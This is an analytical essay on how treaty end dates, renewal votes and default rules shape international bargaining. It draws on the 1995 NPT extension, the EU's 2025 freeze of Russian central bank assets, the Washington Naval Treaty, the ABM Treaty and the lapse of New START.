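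Negotiators have some reason to run late. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz (2014) imagine two people dividing a dollar before a deadline. Each expects to be in the stronger position at the deadline and to get three quarters of the money then. If a dollar at the deadline is worth more than two thirds of a dollar today, each values waiting at more than half a dollar today, so no split today can satisfy both. They settle at the deadline, when further delay would leave both with nothing.

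An approaching end date also discourages investments that pay off only if the treaty survives, such as a car factory in Mexico that depends on the USMCA. *Contracting on Time* (2005), a theoretical paper on business contracts, shows that fixed terms need not have this effect. The parties can get efficient investment from a series of fixed-term contracts if they keep renegotiating them, or from a permanent contract that either party can end with advance notice. For treaties, this suggests renewing long before the final years. The USMCA's drafters intended its six-yearly reviews to do this.

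Arms limits have a more serious problem, because each party must consider what the others will do after the limit expires. A state that fears an arms race will stay ready to build, and its rivals will notice. In the illustration, signing a limit that lapses is worth 2 more to B than waiting. If preparing for the lapse reduced B's payoff from signing by more than 2, B would refuse that limit as well.

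In theory, a known end date could undo cooperation from the start. Cheating in the last period can't be punished later, so both sides cheat then. That removes the reason to cooperate in the period before, and so on back to the beginning. Fearon gives this little weight, because small changes to the model, such as uncertainty about when the last period will come, can prevent it. States also keep dealing with each other after a treaty ends. They are more likely to prepare openly for expiry than to cheat years ahead of it.

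### Waiting for a rival government to change

A change of government can shift a state's interests as much as a change in the level of danger. Whether it is worth waiting for a new government depends partly on how voters respond to the deal. In *Reelection and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model a foreign government that pays a domestic one to carry out a project, such as an economic reform. The winner of the next domestic election can renegotiate, and the first payment stands if the two governments don't reach a new agreement.

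If the deal does not affect the election, the two governments sign whenever they jointly gain from the project today, whatever they believe about who will win.

If voters take the deal into account, a poor one may lead them to elect a party hostile to the project, because it can more credibly threaten to walk away and so win better terms. If the deal is already generous, they may prefer a friendly party that will keep it. A friendly government and its foreign partner therefore both benefit from generous terms before an election, while a hostile government that wins such terms makes its own defeat more likely.

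| Government in office | If the project brings a joint gain now | If it brings a joint loss now |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly to the project | It signs | It signs only if the election is fairly close |
| Hostile to the project | It signs only if the election is not too close | It does not sign |

A state negotiating with a hostile government shortly before an election should therefore expect delay, while one negotiating with a friendly government has reason to hurry and to offer more. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite evidence that the International Monetary Fund demands milder labour reforms in loans agreed within six months of an election.

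Optimism can delay agreement whoever is in office. In Simsek and Yildiz's model, an election works like a deadline because it resets bargaining power for several years. If each side expects the result to favour it, both wait, and at least one will be disappointed. They cite a finding that from 1947 to 1990 the US Congress passed 25 per cent fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. The model predicts longer delays when the incumbent cannot run again. Their data show a difference in that direction, but it is not statistically significant.

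A short interim agreement should suffer less from this delay, since it leaves the terms after the election open. Its end date still needs care, because a date just after a change of government leaves the new leaders very little time. New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, sixteen days after Joe Biden became president. Russia had offered to extend it for five years without conditions, while the Trump administration wanted a freeze on all warheads in return for a shorter extension. Biden accepted the five years, and the extension took effect two days before the deadline. Waiting had worked for Russia, but if Trump had won, Russia would have had about three months to accept his terms, change his mind or lose the treaty.

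## Can a majority vote or a milder fallback weaken the veto?

An end date can persuade a cautious state to sign a treaty, but if every party must agree to an extension, any one of them can end the treaty by refusing. Negotiators can reduce that power by letting a majority decide, or by choosing a fallback less drastic than having no treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, provided for extension by majority vote.

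### A single vote after 25 years

In 1965 the United States and the Soviet Union each drafted a treaty with no end date. Other governments objected, as Graham recounts in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*. Italy's negotiator warned against putting future generations in an "iron corset", and Switzerland did not want to be bound forever if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Italy suggested fixed terms that would renew automatically, except for governments that gave six months' notice.

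The two superpowers offered a compromise in January 1968, which became article X.2. Twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, a conference would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needed a majority of all the parties, so no single state had a veto. By 1995 the treaty had 178 parties, so 90 had to agree. Abstaining or not attending had the same effect as voting no.

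The article does not say what happens if no option wins a majority. In 1988 Nigeria, which was a party, and India, which was not, told the United Nations that the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham, then general counsel of the US arms control agency, replied a year later that the treaty would continue until a majority decided otherwise.

His employer had an interest in that reading, but he had good evidence for it. Neither option in the article ends the treaty at the 25-year mark, and Egypt accepted the clause on the understanding that it could not have that effect. Graham found no government that had argued otherwise during the negotiations. The best argument against this reading is that the word "extended" suggests something would otherwise run out.

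The two readings favored different states. If Graham was right, states that wanted a permanent treaty could get one through a deadlock, while those that wanted a fixed period needed 90 votes. If Nigeria was right, a deadlock would end the treaty, so the supporters of permanence needed the 90 votes. Since nobody could be sure which reading was right, both sides had reason to avoid a deadlock.

The nuclear powers gave up their veto only over the treaty's duration. An amendment still needs a majority that includes every party with nuclear weapons and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance. Graham concluded that the conference could not attach new conditions to an extension without amending the treaty. The nuclear powers could therefore lose the vote on duration without having to accept a new duty to disarm.

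### The 1995 conference

The conference opened in New York on 17 April 1995, and 175 parties attended. The Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala presided. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) describes how Russia and the Western nuclear powers had already lobbied governments around the world for an indefinite, unconditional extension.

Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement preferred fixed periods because they wanted regular chances to hold the nuclear powers to their article VI promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Malaysia pointed out that the two largest nuclear powers had 40,000 warheads, up from 38,700 in 1970.

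"Fixed periods" could mean several things. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, non-aligned states had discussed 25-year periods with or without a vote between them. A South African legal analysis identified a version in which each new period would need a positive vote. These options had different defaults:

| Option | If no majority forms when a period ends |
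|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | There is no period to end, and the treaty continues |
| One fixed period | The treaty ends in any case |
| Successive periods, renewed automatically | A new period begins |
| Successive periods, each needing a positive vote | The treaty ends |

The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three rival proposals. Canada's, for indefinite extension, had 111 sponsors. Indonesia's, for rolling 25-year periods, had 14, and Mexico submitted the third. The supporters of indefinite extension therefore had 21 more states than they needed for a majority and could have forced a vote.

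The states at the conference preferred not to rely on a bare majority. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group that followed the conference, reports a shared understanding that a bare majority would be enough legally but not politically. The minority could not block the decision, but it had bargaining power because an outvoted state could withdraw from the treaty, or stay and cooperate grudgingly with inspections.

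Dhanapala negotiated a package of three decisions with representatives of the main groups:

- Conferences to review the treaty would continue every five years, with better preparation.
- The parties adopted principles and objectives for disarmament, which included completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996.
- The treaty would continue indefinitely.

Britain, Russia and the United States also sponsored a resolution supporting a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which mattered to Arab states because Israel had not joined the treaty. The promise of a test ban probably helped most. Dhanapala and Rydell say the American decision to stop testing and negotiate a ban was crucial. PIR Center's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (2025) argues that states without nuclear weapons would have been less inclined to support indefinite extension if there had been no ban talks.

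On 11 May Dhanapala told the delegates that a majority clearly existed, so they did not need to vote, and asked whether anyone objected. Nobody did, but several delegations then spoke up to disagree. Syria said it could not accept the extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty. Jordan still thought rolling periods were the best solution but deferred to the majority. Malaysia said there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different outcome. Even if the proposal had no supporters beyond its 111 sponsors, at least 22 of them would have had to vote against it for that to happen.

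### Did states without nuclear weapons give up their leverage?

Malaysia's delegate called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers, and critics have made similar complaints since. They have a case, because the nuclear powers no longer need anyone's vote to keep the treaty, and the disarmament promises in the package were political commitments rather than amendments. The test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty continued regardless.

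The approaching vote had also produced results. If the prospect of losing it helped bring about the test ban talks, another vote in 2020 might have produced results too.

However, Malaysia's own warhead figures show that the end date had done little for disarmament before the final few years. The American and Russian stockpiles have since shrunk by more than two thirds. Most of that reduction came from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between the two countries, so it is little evidence for indefinite extension, but it does suggest that the lack of a recurring vote was not the main obstacle to disarmament.

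The larger difficulty is that the threat to let the treaty lapse was hard to believe. Most states without nuclear weapons benefit from the treaty because it stops their neighbours from building them, so they would have endangered themselves by letting it lapse to punish the nuclear powers. An expert quoted in PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* (2025) says a single fixed period would have been a "death sentence" for the treaty.

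Rolling periods that renewed automatically would have avoided that danger, but they would have added little to the five-yearly reviews. Only periods that needed a positive vote to renew would have given the non-nuclear states a real threat, which they could have used only by acting together, once every 25 years. These states gave up something of value in 1995, though less than "carte blanche" implies, and they were poorly placed to get much in return. Malaysia and its allies asked for deadlines on several disarmament measures, but the nuclear powers were confident that they had the votes and refused most of these deadlines.

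### How the European Union reversed a default

In December 2025 the European Union changed both the voting rule and the default for one of its measures against Russia. This was a decision under EU law, not a treaty extension, but it shows that a majority can get around a veto when it has another legal route.

The EU froze the Russian central bank's assets in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of them are at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. Because the freeze was a foreign policy sanction, all 27 members had to agree to renew it every six months, and a single refusal could have released the money. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, repeatedly threatened to block renewals of the sanctions but always backed down, according to Ukrinform's *EU backs indefinite freeze of Russian assets*.

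The new measure rests on article 122(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets member governments, voting in the Council, take measures "appropriate to the economic situation". Such measures require a proposal from the European Commission and a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament has no vote.

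*Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) bans any transfer of the assets and calls the ban temporary, but sets no end date. The ban is to end when Russia has stopped the war, has paid Ukraine enough reparations for reconstruction and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The Commission must review the measure every year, starting by 31 December 2026. According to Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025), ending the ban also requires a qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission.

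| | Sanctions rule | Regulation of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The freeze ends within six months | The transfer ban continues |
| Who can change that | All 27 members together | A qualified majority, if the Commission proposes it |

A state can therefore no longer release the assets by refusing to vote. The Commission, or a large enough minority of members, can now keep them frozen.

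Hungary and Slovakia voted against the regulation and all other member states voted for it, according to the Council of the EU's official Romanian-language record, *Regulament al Consiliului privind măsurile de urgență pentru abordarea dificultăților economice grave* (2025). Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta attached a statement that their votes set no precedent for foreign policy and did not settle how the EU might use the assets. The measure would have passed even if those four had also voted against it, because the six countries together have only about a fifth of the EU's population.

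Hungary mainly objected that the ban was a sanction under another name, so the Council still needed unanimity. It added that article 122 allows only temporary measures, and that there was no emergency because the existing freeze ran until 31 January 2026. The Commission answered that the regulation has a different purpose, to protect the EU's economy.

The preamble lists economic damage, including more than €365 billion that members spent on energy support from 2022 to 2024. But two of the three conditions for ending the ban are peace and reparations, which look more like foreign policy aims. A legal commentary, Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), concludes that the Council exceeded its powers.

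The EU's courts will have to settle this. Russia's central bank challenged the regulation on 27 February 2026, according to Interfax's *CBR challenges regulation blocking its assets in EU court* (2026). One of its arguments is that the Council needed unanimity. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that in October the General Court allowed the Commission and 12 member states to join the case on the Council's side. Those 12 did not include any of the four governments that had voted yes with reservations.

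In a separate case in September, the court dismissed a Hungarian challenge to aid for Ukraine funded from frozen Russian assets, holding that it had no jurisdiction over foreign policy decisions, according to Euronews' *EU court dismisses Hungary's challenge to Russian asset aid* (2026). The Council can't easily use that reasoning in the central bank's case, since it maintains that the December regulation is economic policy. If the court annuls the regulation, the assets will be frozen only under the old measure, which any member will again be able to end by refusing to renew it.

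Kreilinger warned that governments that lost their veto might retaliate by using others. In 2026 Hungary blocked a €90 billion loan to Ukraine and a new package of sanctions, but it cited an interruption to its supplies of Russian oil. It dropped its opposition once the oil flowed again, according to Belga's *EU formally approves €90bn Ukraine loan and 20th Russia sanctions package*. The episode is weak evidence of retaliation, but it shows that the majority had removed only one of Hungary's vetoes.

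The EU could do this because its members had already agreed to accept majority votes in some areas and to obey a common court. A state negotiating a new treaty has not yet agreed to anything, so it can refuse any rule that would weaken its position.

### Fewer required consenters

Majority renewal weakens a state that the others would have to compensate under unanimity. In the ten-state missile treaty, the state that gained least could expect 7.2 from the others if all ten had to agree. If seven votes are enough, the other nine can renew the treaty without its vote, so they don't have to compensate it.

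Such a state may still sign because it gains from the treaty. A state that fears the treaty will become a burden has more reason to refuse, unless it can withdraw without losing much. But that option limits what the majority can achieve, since a missile cap may not be worth keeping without the state that has the largest arsenal. A majority rule therefore works best against states that would lose a lot by leaving or whose departure would matter little to the others.

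The nuclear powers accepted a majority vote on extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the worst result the vote could produce was an extension for a fixed period. They would almost certainly not have agreed to let a majority decide how many warheads they could keep.

### A short automatic extension

The parties can also agree in advance that an expiring treaty will continue for, say, a year while they negotiate. This extension takes effect automatically, even if one government is distracted or between elections. Under a similar EU rule, if the members miss the deadline for a new long-term budget, the last year's spending ceilings stay in force until they agree. Russia's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits for another year, by contrast, needed an American answer.

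The state that least fears a lapse loses power, because it can no longer threaten its partners with an imminent deadline. It loses very little if the extension is short and happens only once, because its partners care almost as much about a loss one year away as about an immediate one. The USMCA's ten-year delay before a lapse weakens the threat far more.

An extension that can repeat without limit amounts to a continuation default. A state that likes the existing terms could then stall indefinitely, so a state that dislikes them should insist on a single extension or refuse to sign. Even a single extension may only move the last-minute bargaining to the new deadline.

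### A partial fallback

Some duties could also survive if the parties fail to renew the whole treaty. The EU now has something close to this. If one member blocks the renewal of the Russia sanctions, other restrictions will lapse, but the ban on transferring the Russian central bank's assets will continue.

The earlier example of states A and B shows the effect on bargaining. Let vA and vB again be their gains from the full treaty, and let fA and fB be their gains from the duties that survive. If they split the remaining surplus equally, then:

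**Payment from B to A = [(vB − vA) − (fB − fA)] / 2**

If half the treaty survives and gives each state half of its usual gain or loss, the payment also falls by half:

| Fallback | B pays A if they gain 6 (A) and 10 (B) | B pays A if A loses 2 and B gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 2 | 6 |
| Half the treaty | 1 | 3 |
| The whole treaty | 0 | 0 to 2, depending on A's exit cost |

A loses power here because it can no longer threaten B with the loss of everything. It might refuse to sign for that reason, or because it expects the surviving duties to be those that burden it most. If, for example, the surviving half gives B 5 but leaves A with its entire loss of 2, the payment falls to 2.5. The negotiators would therefore have to bargain over which duties survive as well as over the treaty itself.

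### Separate defaults for limits and monitoring

A treaty's limits and the arrangements for checking them can expire at different times. Russia exploited such a gap when it closed the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea while the sanctions stayed in force.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 had a similar gap by design. It banned a class of American and Soviet missiles with no end date, but its inspections ended in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence. Russia denied the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors visiting declared sites might not have found the missile, but they would have given the two governments more to discuss than one side's secret evidence.

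When monitoring lapses first, states without satellites or spies good enough to replace it lose out. They might refuse to sign limits they won't be able to check, while a state with strong intelligence services may be happy to let inspections end.

Negotiators could instead let the limits lapse and keep the monitoring. If a missile cap ended but inspections continued for two more years, each state would see whether its rivals were building and would have less reason to arm on suspicion alone. A state planning a rapid build-up would lose the advantage of surprise. A weaker state that relies on secrecy to protect a small arsenal might also be left more vulnerable, because inspectors could reveal where its missiles are while its rivals are free to build more.

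## Which default favours the leader, the laggard or the state content with existing terms?

The *leader* is the state ahead in the capability that a treaty limits, and the *laggard* is the state behind. A leader has reason to want the treaty to lapse only if it expects to stay ahead in the open race that would follow. A lapse default favours whichever state expects to gain strength before the renewal date, while a continuation default favours a state that expects to lose strength or that does well under the existing terms.

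### The same leader with a wider or narrower lead

Suppose a treaty caps two states' long-range missiles for ten years. The leader would win a missile race but would rather not pay for one, so the cap is worth 4 to it over the decade, compared with no treaty. The cap is worth 8 to the laggard, which would otherwise pay for a race and lose it.

The gap may have changed by the renewal date. If the leader has designed a much better missile, the cap stops it from using that advantage and is now worth −2 to it, while the laggard needs protection more than before and values the cap at 10. If the laggard has instead caught up and can build missiles faster, the cap is worth 8 to the old leader and only 4 to the laggard.

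The earlier payment formulas, which assume that the two states can pay each other and split any surplus equally, give these results:

| Gap at renewal | Value to the leader | Value to the laggard | Payment under lapse | Payment under continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 8 | Laggard pays 2 | None |
| Wider | −2 | 10 | Laggard pays 6 | Laggard pays 2, less the leader's exit cost |
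| Closed | 8 | 4 | Leader pays 2 | None |

If the lead widens and the leader's exit cost is zero, it receives 6 under lapse and 2 under continuation, a difference of 4. If the gap closes, lapse leaves it 2 worse off. A leader that expects one of these two outcomes should want a lapse default if it puts the chance of a wider lead above one in three. If its exit cost is 2 or more, it would get no payment under continuation, and the threshold falls to one in four.

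The laggard loses whatever the leader gains from the choice of default, so two governments that make the same forecast will want different defaults. They may find it easiest to agree when their forecasts conflict. If each expects to gain on the other, both will want an end date, and one of them will regret it. If each fears decline, both will want a permanent treaty.

A leader can also need the treaty more than the laggard does. It may have more to lose from an accident or a war, or its voters may resent the cost of a race it would win. If the cap is worth 10 to the leader and 3 to the laggard, the leader has to pay the laggard 3.5 to renew it under a lapse default, even though the leader is still ahead.

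A state content with the existing terms usually does better under continuation. In the first row of the table, however, both states are content, but the leader would get 2 more under lapse because it gains less from the treaty than its partner does. Continuation helps a contented state that gains more than the others. The nuclear powers that pressed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995 were in this position, because the treaty let them keep weapons that it denied to others.

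### Why a declining state may refuse a short treaty

If both governments expect the gap to close, the leader can foresee that it will have to pay 2 at renewal. The laggard could promise today to renew on the old terms, but in ten years it will do better by asking for more. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have used this *commitment problem* to explain why states sometimes fight wars that both would rather avoid. A declining state may attack because its rival cannot credibly promise to treat it leniently later.

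A declining state that is offered a treaty can take the milder option of refusing and using its lead while it lasts. Suppose that building missiles at full speed now would preserve the lead, and that in the second decade this would be worth 11 more to the leader than having neither a treaty nor a lead. Suppose also that neither state pays the other at signing.

| Leader's choice | First decade | Second decade | Total |
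|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and build | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Sign a ten-year treaty | 4 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 10 |
| Sign a permanent treaty | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The leader would sign a permanent treaty but refuse a ten-year one. The laggard could persuade the leader to accept the ten-year treaty by paying it a little more than 1 at signing. If the laggard cannot pay, it may have to give up the end date, which would have earned it 2 at renewal. An end date can therefore deter a state that expects to decline from signing, just as a permanent limit can deter a state that may later want to be free of it.

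A permanent treaty reassures the leader only if the laggard is unlikely to leave. The laggard still gains 4 from the treaty in the second decade, so it has no reason to leave for good. But if it can withdraw without losing much and then offer to return, it can reopen the terms anyway, and the leader is little better off than under a treaty with an end date.

A state's bargaining position may also weaken because it has kept its side of an agreement. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, models two states that can choose deep or shallow cooperation. Deep cooperation brings larger gains but requires changes that are hard to reverse, such as letting a whole industry close. These changes would leave "vulnerable" states much worse off if cooperation later failed, so their partners could then demand new terms.

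In the model, only the state itself knows whether it is vulnerable. If the others knew too, they could compensate vulnerable states in advance. A state that is not vulnerable has a reason to claim that it is, because it will then either receive compensation or avoid paying it. Urpelainen finds that a forum for talks alone does not solve this problem between unequal partners, even when deep cooperation would produce a large joint gain.

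One Canadian critic of the 1988 free trade agreement with the United States warned that after Canadian industry had adapted to the agreement, Washington could threaten to cancel it to win further concessions. A state that closes its missile factories under an arms limit could face the same threat, since a rival may falsely claim to have closed its own.

### How a treaty changes the gap

So far the gap between the leader and the laggard has widened or closed for reasons outside the treaty. But the form of the treaty's limits also affects how strong each state will be at renewal.

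A treaty that fixes a ratio between forces tends to preserve the gap between leader and laggard. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battle fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan at 15:15:10, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. With some exceptions, it also barred new capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years from November 1921. But its definition of a capital ship left out vessels of up to 10,000 tons with guns of 8 inches or less, so navies could still compete in cruisers. Costlow, writing about the conference for the National Institute for Public Policy, concludes that arms control typically moves competition into areas the agreement does not cover. A state can therefore keep its lead in the limited weapon but lose ground overall.

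A common ceiling lets the laggard catch up. If two states may each have 1,000 missiles, and the leader already has 1,000 while the laggard has 600, only the laggard can grow. The laggard can also gain knowledge by studying published research, buying equipment, hiring foreign engineers or stealing designs. A leader that accepts a common ceiling should therefore expect to be in a weaker position at renewal and be wary of a default under which the treaty lapses.

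Preparing for a treaty's expiry also changes what each state would pay to renew it. Suppose the leader in the missile example secretly gets ready to build, which improves its outcome without a treaty by 2. The treaty's value to the leader falls from 4 to 2, and the laggard's payment under lapse rises from 2 to 3. If the preparations also worsen the laggard's outcome without a treaty by 2, the payment rises to 4. Either state may therefore gain from preparing even if it intends to renew, although the effort produces nothing for the two states together.

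Finke sees this danger in a time-limited agreement on AI. Developers who felt sure that governments would not renew it could spend its last years preparing for a larger effort. Negotiators might then have to restrict those preparations too, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

New START left the United States and Russia plenty of room to prepare. The Russian news agency TASS notes that the treaty did not count stored warheads, which either country could deploy fairly quickly. American submarines went from 24 usable missile tubes each to 20 under the treaty. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast by two arms control specialists, Lewis says his impression is that the navy disabled the tubes in a way it could reverse (Lewis and Stein, 2026).

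### When a third state catches up

A treaty can become less valuable to both members when a state outside it grows stronger. Suppose a missile cap is worth 4 to the leader and 8 to the laggard, and then a third state starts building missiles. Each member now wants more missiles to deter the third state.

| Loss of value to each member | Leader | Laggard | Joint value | Result under lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
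| 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | Laggard pays 2 |
| 5 | −1 | 3 | 2 | Laggard pays 2 |
| 7 | −3 | 1 | −2 | The treaty ends |

If both members lose equally, the payment stays the same until the treaty is no longer worth keeping. The laggard can't save the treaty at that point, because it would pay at most 1 and the leader would need 3. Under continuation the leader would also withdraw, unless its exit cost were at least 2.

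The two members could try to bring the newcomer into the treaty, but a state that is still far behind has little reason to accept a limit. The larger powers might have to cut their own forces first. Outsiders also affect how long a notice period should be. Finke argues that members of an AI agreement must be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outsider that is quickly acquiring computing power.

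### Testing the argument on three treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and New START all limited major weapons and ended when at least one main party no longer wanted them.

| Treaty | In force from | Rule for ending it | What happened | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | Ran to the end of 1936 at least; any one power could end it for all on two years' notice | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 |
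| ABM Treaty | 3 October 1972 | No end date; either party could leave on six months' notice | The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| New START | 5 February 2011 | Ten years, with an extension of up to five | The parties used the full extension in 2021 | 5 February 2026 |

Three cases can prove little, and these three are not a fair sample. A treaty that survives because its default protects it attracts less attention than one that collapses, so a list of treaties that ended will understate how well continuation by default works. It is also hard to know what governments expected, and if the only evidence that a state expected to gain strength is that it left, no case could disprove the argument.

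### Japan's notice in 1934

Japan was the laggard under the naval treaty, which allowed it a battle fleet two thirds the size of the American or British one. According to the National WWII Museum, its chief delegate in 1922, Katō Tomosaburō, still saw an advantage in the limits because the Americans would have to shrink their fleet. A laggard that expects to lose an arms race should value limits for the same reason.

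By 1934 Japan wanted to replace the ratio with equality. Its ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, called for a common upper limit for all navies in a speech that November, according to *No Ratios* in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. *Japan to Act*, in the same archive, reports that he said in December that Japan would discard half its navy in return for such a limit. The offer would have required larger cuts from the United States and Britain than from Japan. If Japan had halved its treaty allowance from 10 to 5, the other two would each have had to go from 15 to 5 to match it.

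The treaty gave Japan few ways to force a change. Under article XXI (ibiblio text), any power could call a conference if new circumstances affected its naval security, but the powers could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. Japan could end the treaty much more easily, and without giving a reason. In a note delivered with its notice, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito said that Japan had first asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None agreed, so it acted alone.

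Japan faced little immediate penalty for giving notice that it would leave the treaty. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but accepted that any nation may choose not to renew a treaty. A telegram in the U.S. State Department's records likewise distinguishes the notice, which Japan had a legal right to give, from Japan's violation of another treaty, which protected China. The powers met in London a year later, and Japan walked out in January 1936 when the others refused to grant it equality.

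Japan asked for better terms, failed to get them and left, as a state that expects to do better without a treaty should. It's much less clear that Japan had good reason to expect this. III Publishing's notes on Hull's memoirs record his view that the United States and Britain were far wealthier than Japan, which would struggle to keep up if the Americans expanded their navy. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the American fleet by about 70 per cent. On this evidence, Japan was a laggard that needed the treaty it gave up.

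Perhaps Japan's leaders misjudged the race. *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a New Zealand newspaper's report of the notice, held by Papers Past, ran under the words "competition not feared". They may also have cared about equal status for its own sake, or have thought that a larger fleet would help them dominate East Asia even if the Americans built more ships overall. Any of these motives would fit the formulas, because each would lower the treaty's value to Japan. But none follows from Japan's position as a laggard, so someone who knew only the size and wealth of the three powers would probably have predicted the wrong result.

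### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned that if one side built strong defences, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm them. They limited themselves to two defended areas each, then to one in a 1974 protocol. Article XV gave the treaty unlimited duration but let either party leave if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972).

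By 2001 the United States was much richer than Russia and wanted to build defences that the ABM Treaty did not allow. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue" states. In its formal notice, the United States also cited third parties that were developing long-range missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*.

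This closely resembles the missile example after the leader's advantage has widened. Under continuation, the laggard should offer enough to keep the leader in, if the treaty is still worth that much to the laggard. Russia made an offer, but the United States still left. Vladimir Putin said that Russia had been ready to accept "certain modifications" to avoid an American withdrawal, according to AFP's *Putin Wants To Modify ABM Treaty* (2001).

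One explanation is that no change acceptable to Russia would have satisfied Bush, who the Arms Control Association reported wanted "freedom and flexibility" to build defences. Another is that the treaty was no longer worth much to Russia. Putin (2001) called the withdrawal a mistake but said that Russia had long been able to overcome missile defences and was not threatened. He may have been making the best of a decision he could not stop.

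The case fits the argument fairly well, but it is better evidence about the difficulty of leaving a treaty than about defaults. The United States was willing to leave, so it would presumably also have let the treaty lapse in 2001. The default may have mattered more in earlier decades. If the treaty had needed renewal after fifteen years, the decision would have come in 1987, when Ronald Reagan was promoting a large missile defence programme. He could have let the treaty lapse without claiming extraordinary events, or demanded concessions in return for renewing it.

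Leaving had some drawbacks for the United States. Late in 2001, the United States and Russia disagreed over whether to make new cuts in nuclear forces through a treaty or through parallel, non-binding steps, according to *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear*, from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Russia wanted a treaty, and the two presidents signed one on 24 May 2002, three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. Washington may have agreed partly to soften the effect of leaving. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an agreement on long-range weapons that had never entered into force.

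### The end of New START

New START lapsed by default, but Article XIV let the two governments extend it for "no more than five years", according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*. After 2021 no further extension was available, as Lewis and Stein point out. Keeping the treaty in force would therefore have required an amendment, which under Article XV has to go through the same ratification procedures as the original.

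The 2021 extension of New START does not show the payments that the formulas predict. The Biden administration offered five years without conditions, Defense Daily reported, and Russia quickly accepted. The two countries may have valued the treaty about equally, in which case neither would have owed the other a payment. The new administration also had very little time to bargain. Both governments hoped to use the five years to negotiate on other weapons. They held three meetings of a strategic stability dialogue before Washington broke it off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

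Russia's September 2025 offer therefore proposed voluntary restraint, not an extension of the treaty. Lewis and Stein note that it kept the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions or checks, so each side would largely have had to trust the other to comply.

The United States and Russia had similar deployed forces under the treaty, so neither was clearly the leader, but one might still have coped better with expiry. *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's representative to the UN in Geneva, blamed the lapse on Washington's readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He presumably meant its ability to deploy more weapons quickly. If Russia did fear this, it should have been willing to make concessions for renewal, such as letting inspectors return. Instead, it offered equal restraint. Gatilov also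 had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia has stored warheads of its own.

China explains the American refusal better. Donald Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, and Russia could not deliver that whatever it offered. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Moscow has responded that a new treaty should also cover Britain and France. New START therefore fits the argument about a rising third state but hardly tests the one about leaders and laggards.

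The lapse has so far changed less than one might expect. By late September 2026 there was no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). American officials have denied reports of an informal deal to keep to the old limits. As long as both countries appear to stay near those limits anyway, the lack of a treaty harms them less, so they have less reason to hurry to agree on a new one. But either could add warheads without the other's inspectors seeing it.

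Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), a December editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms control agreements, said that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China.

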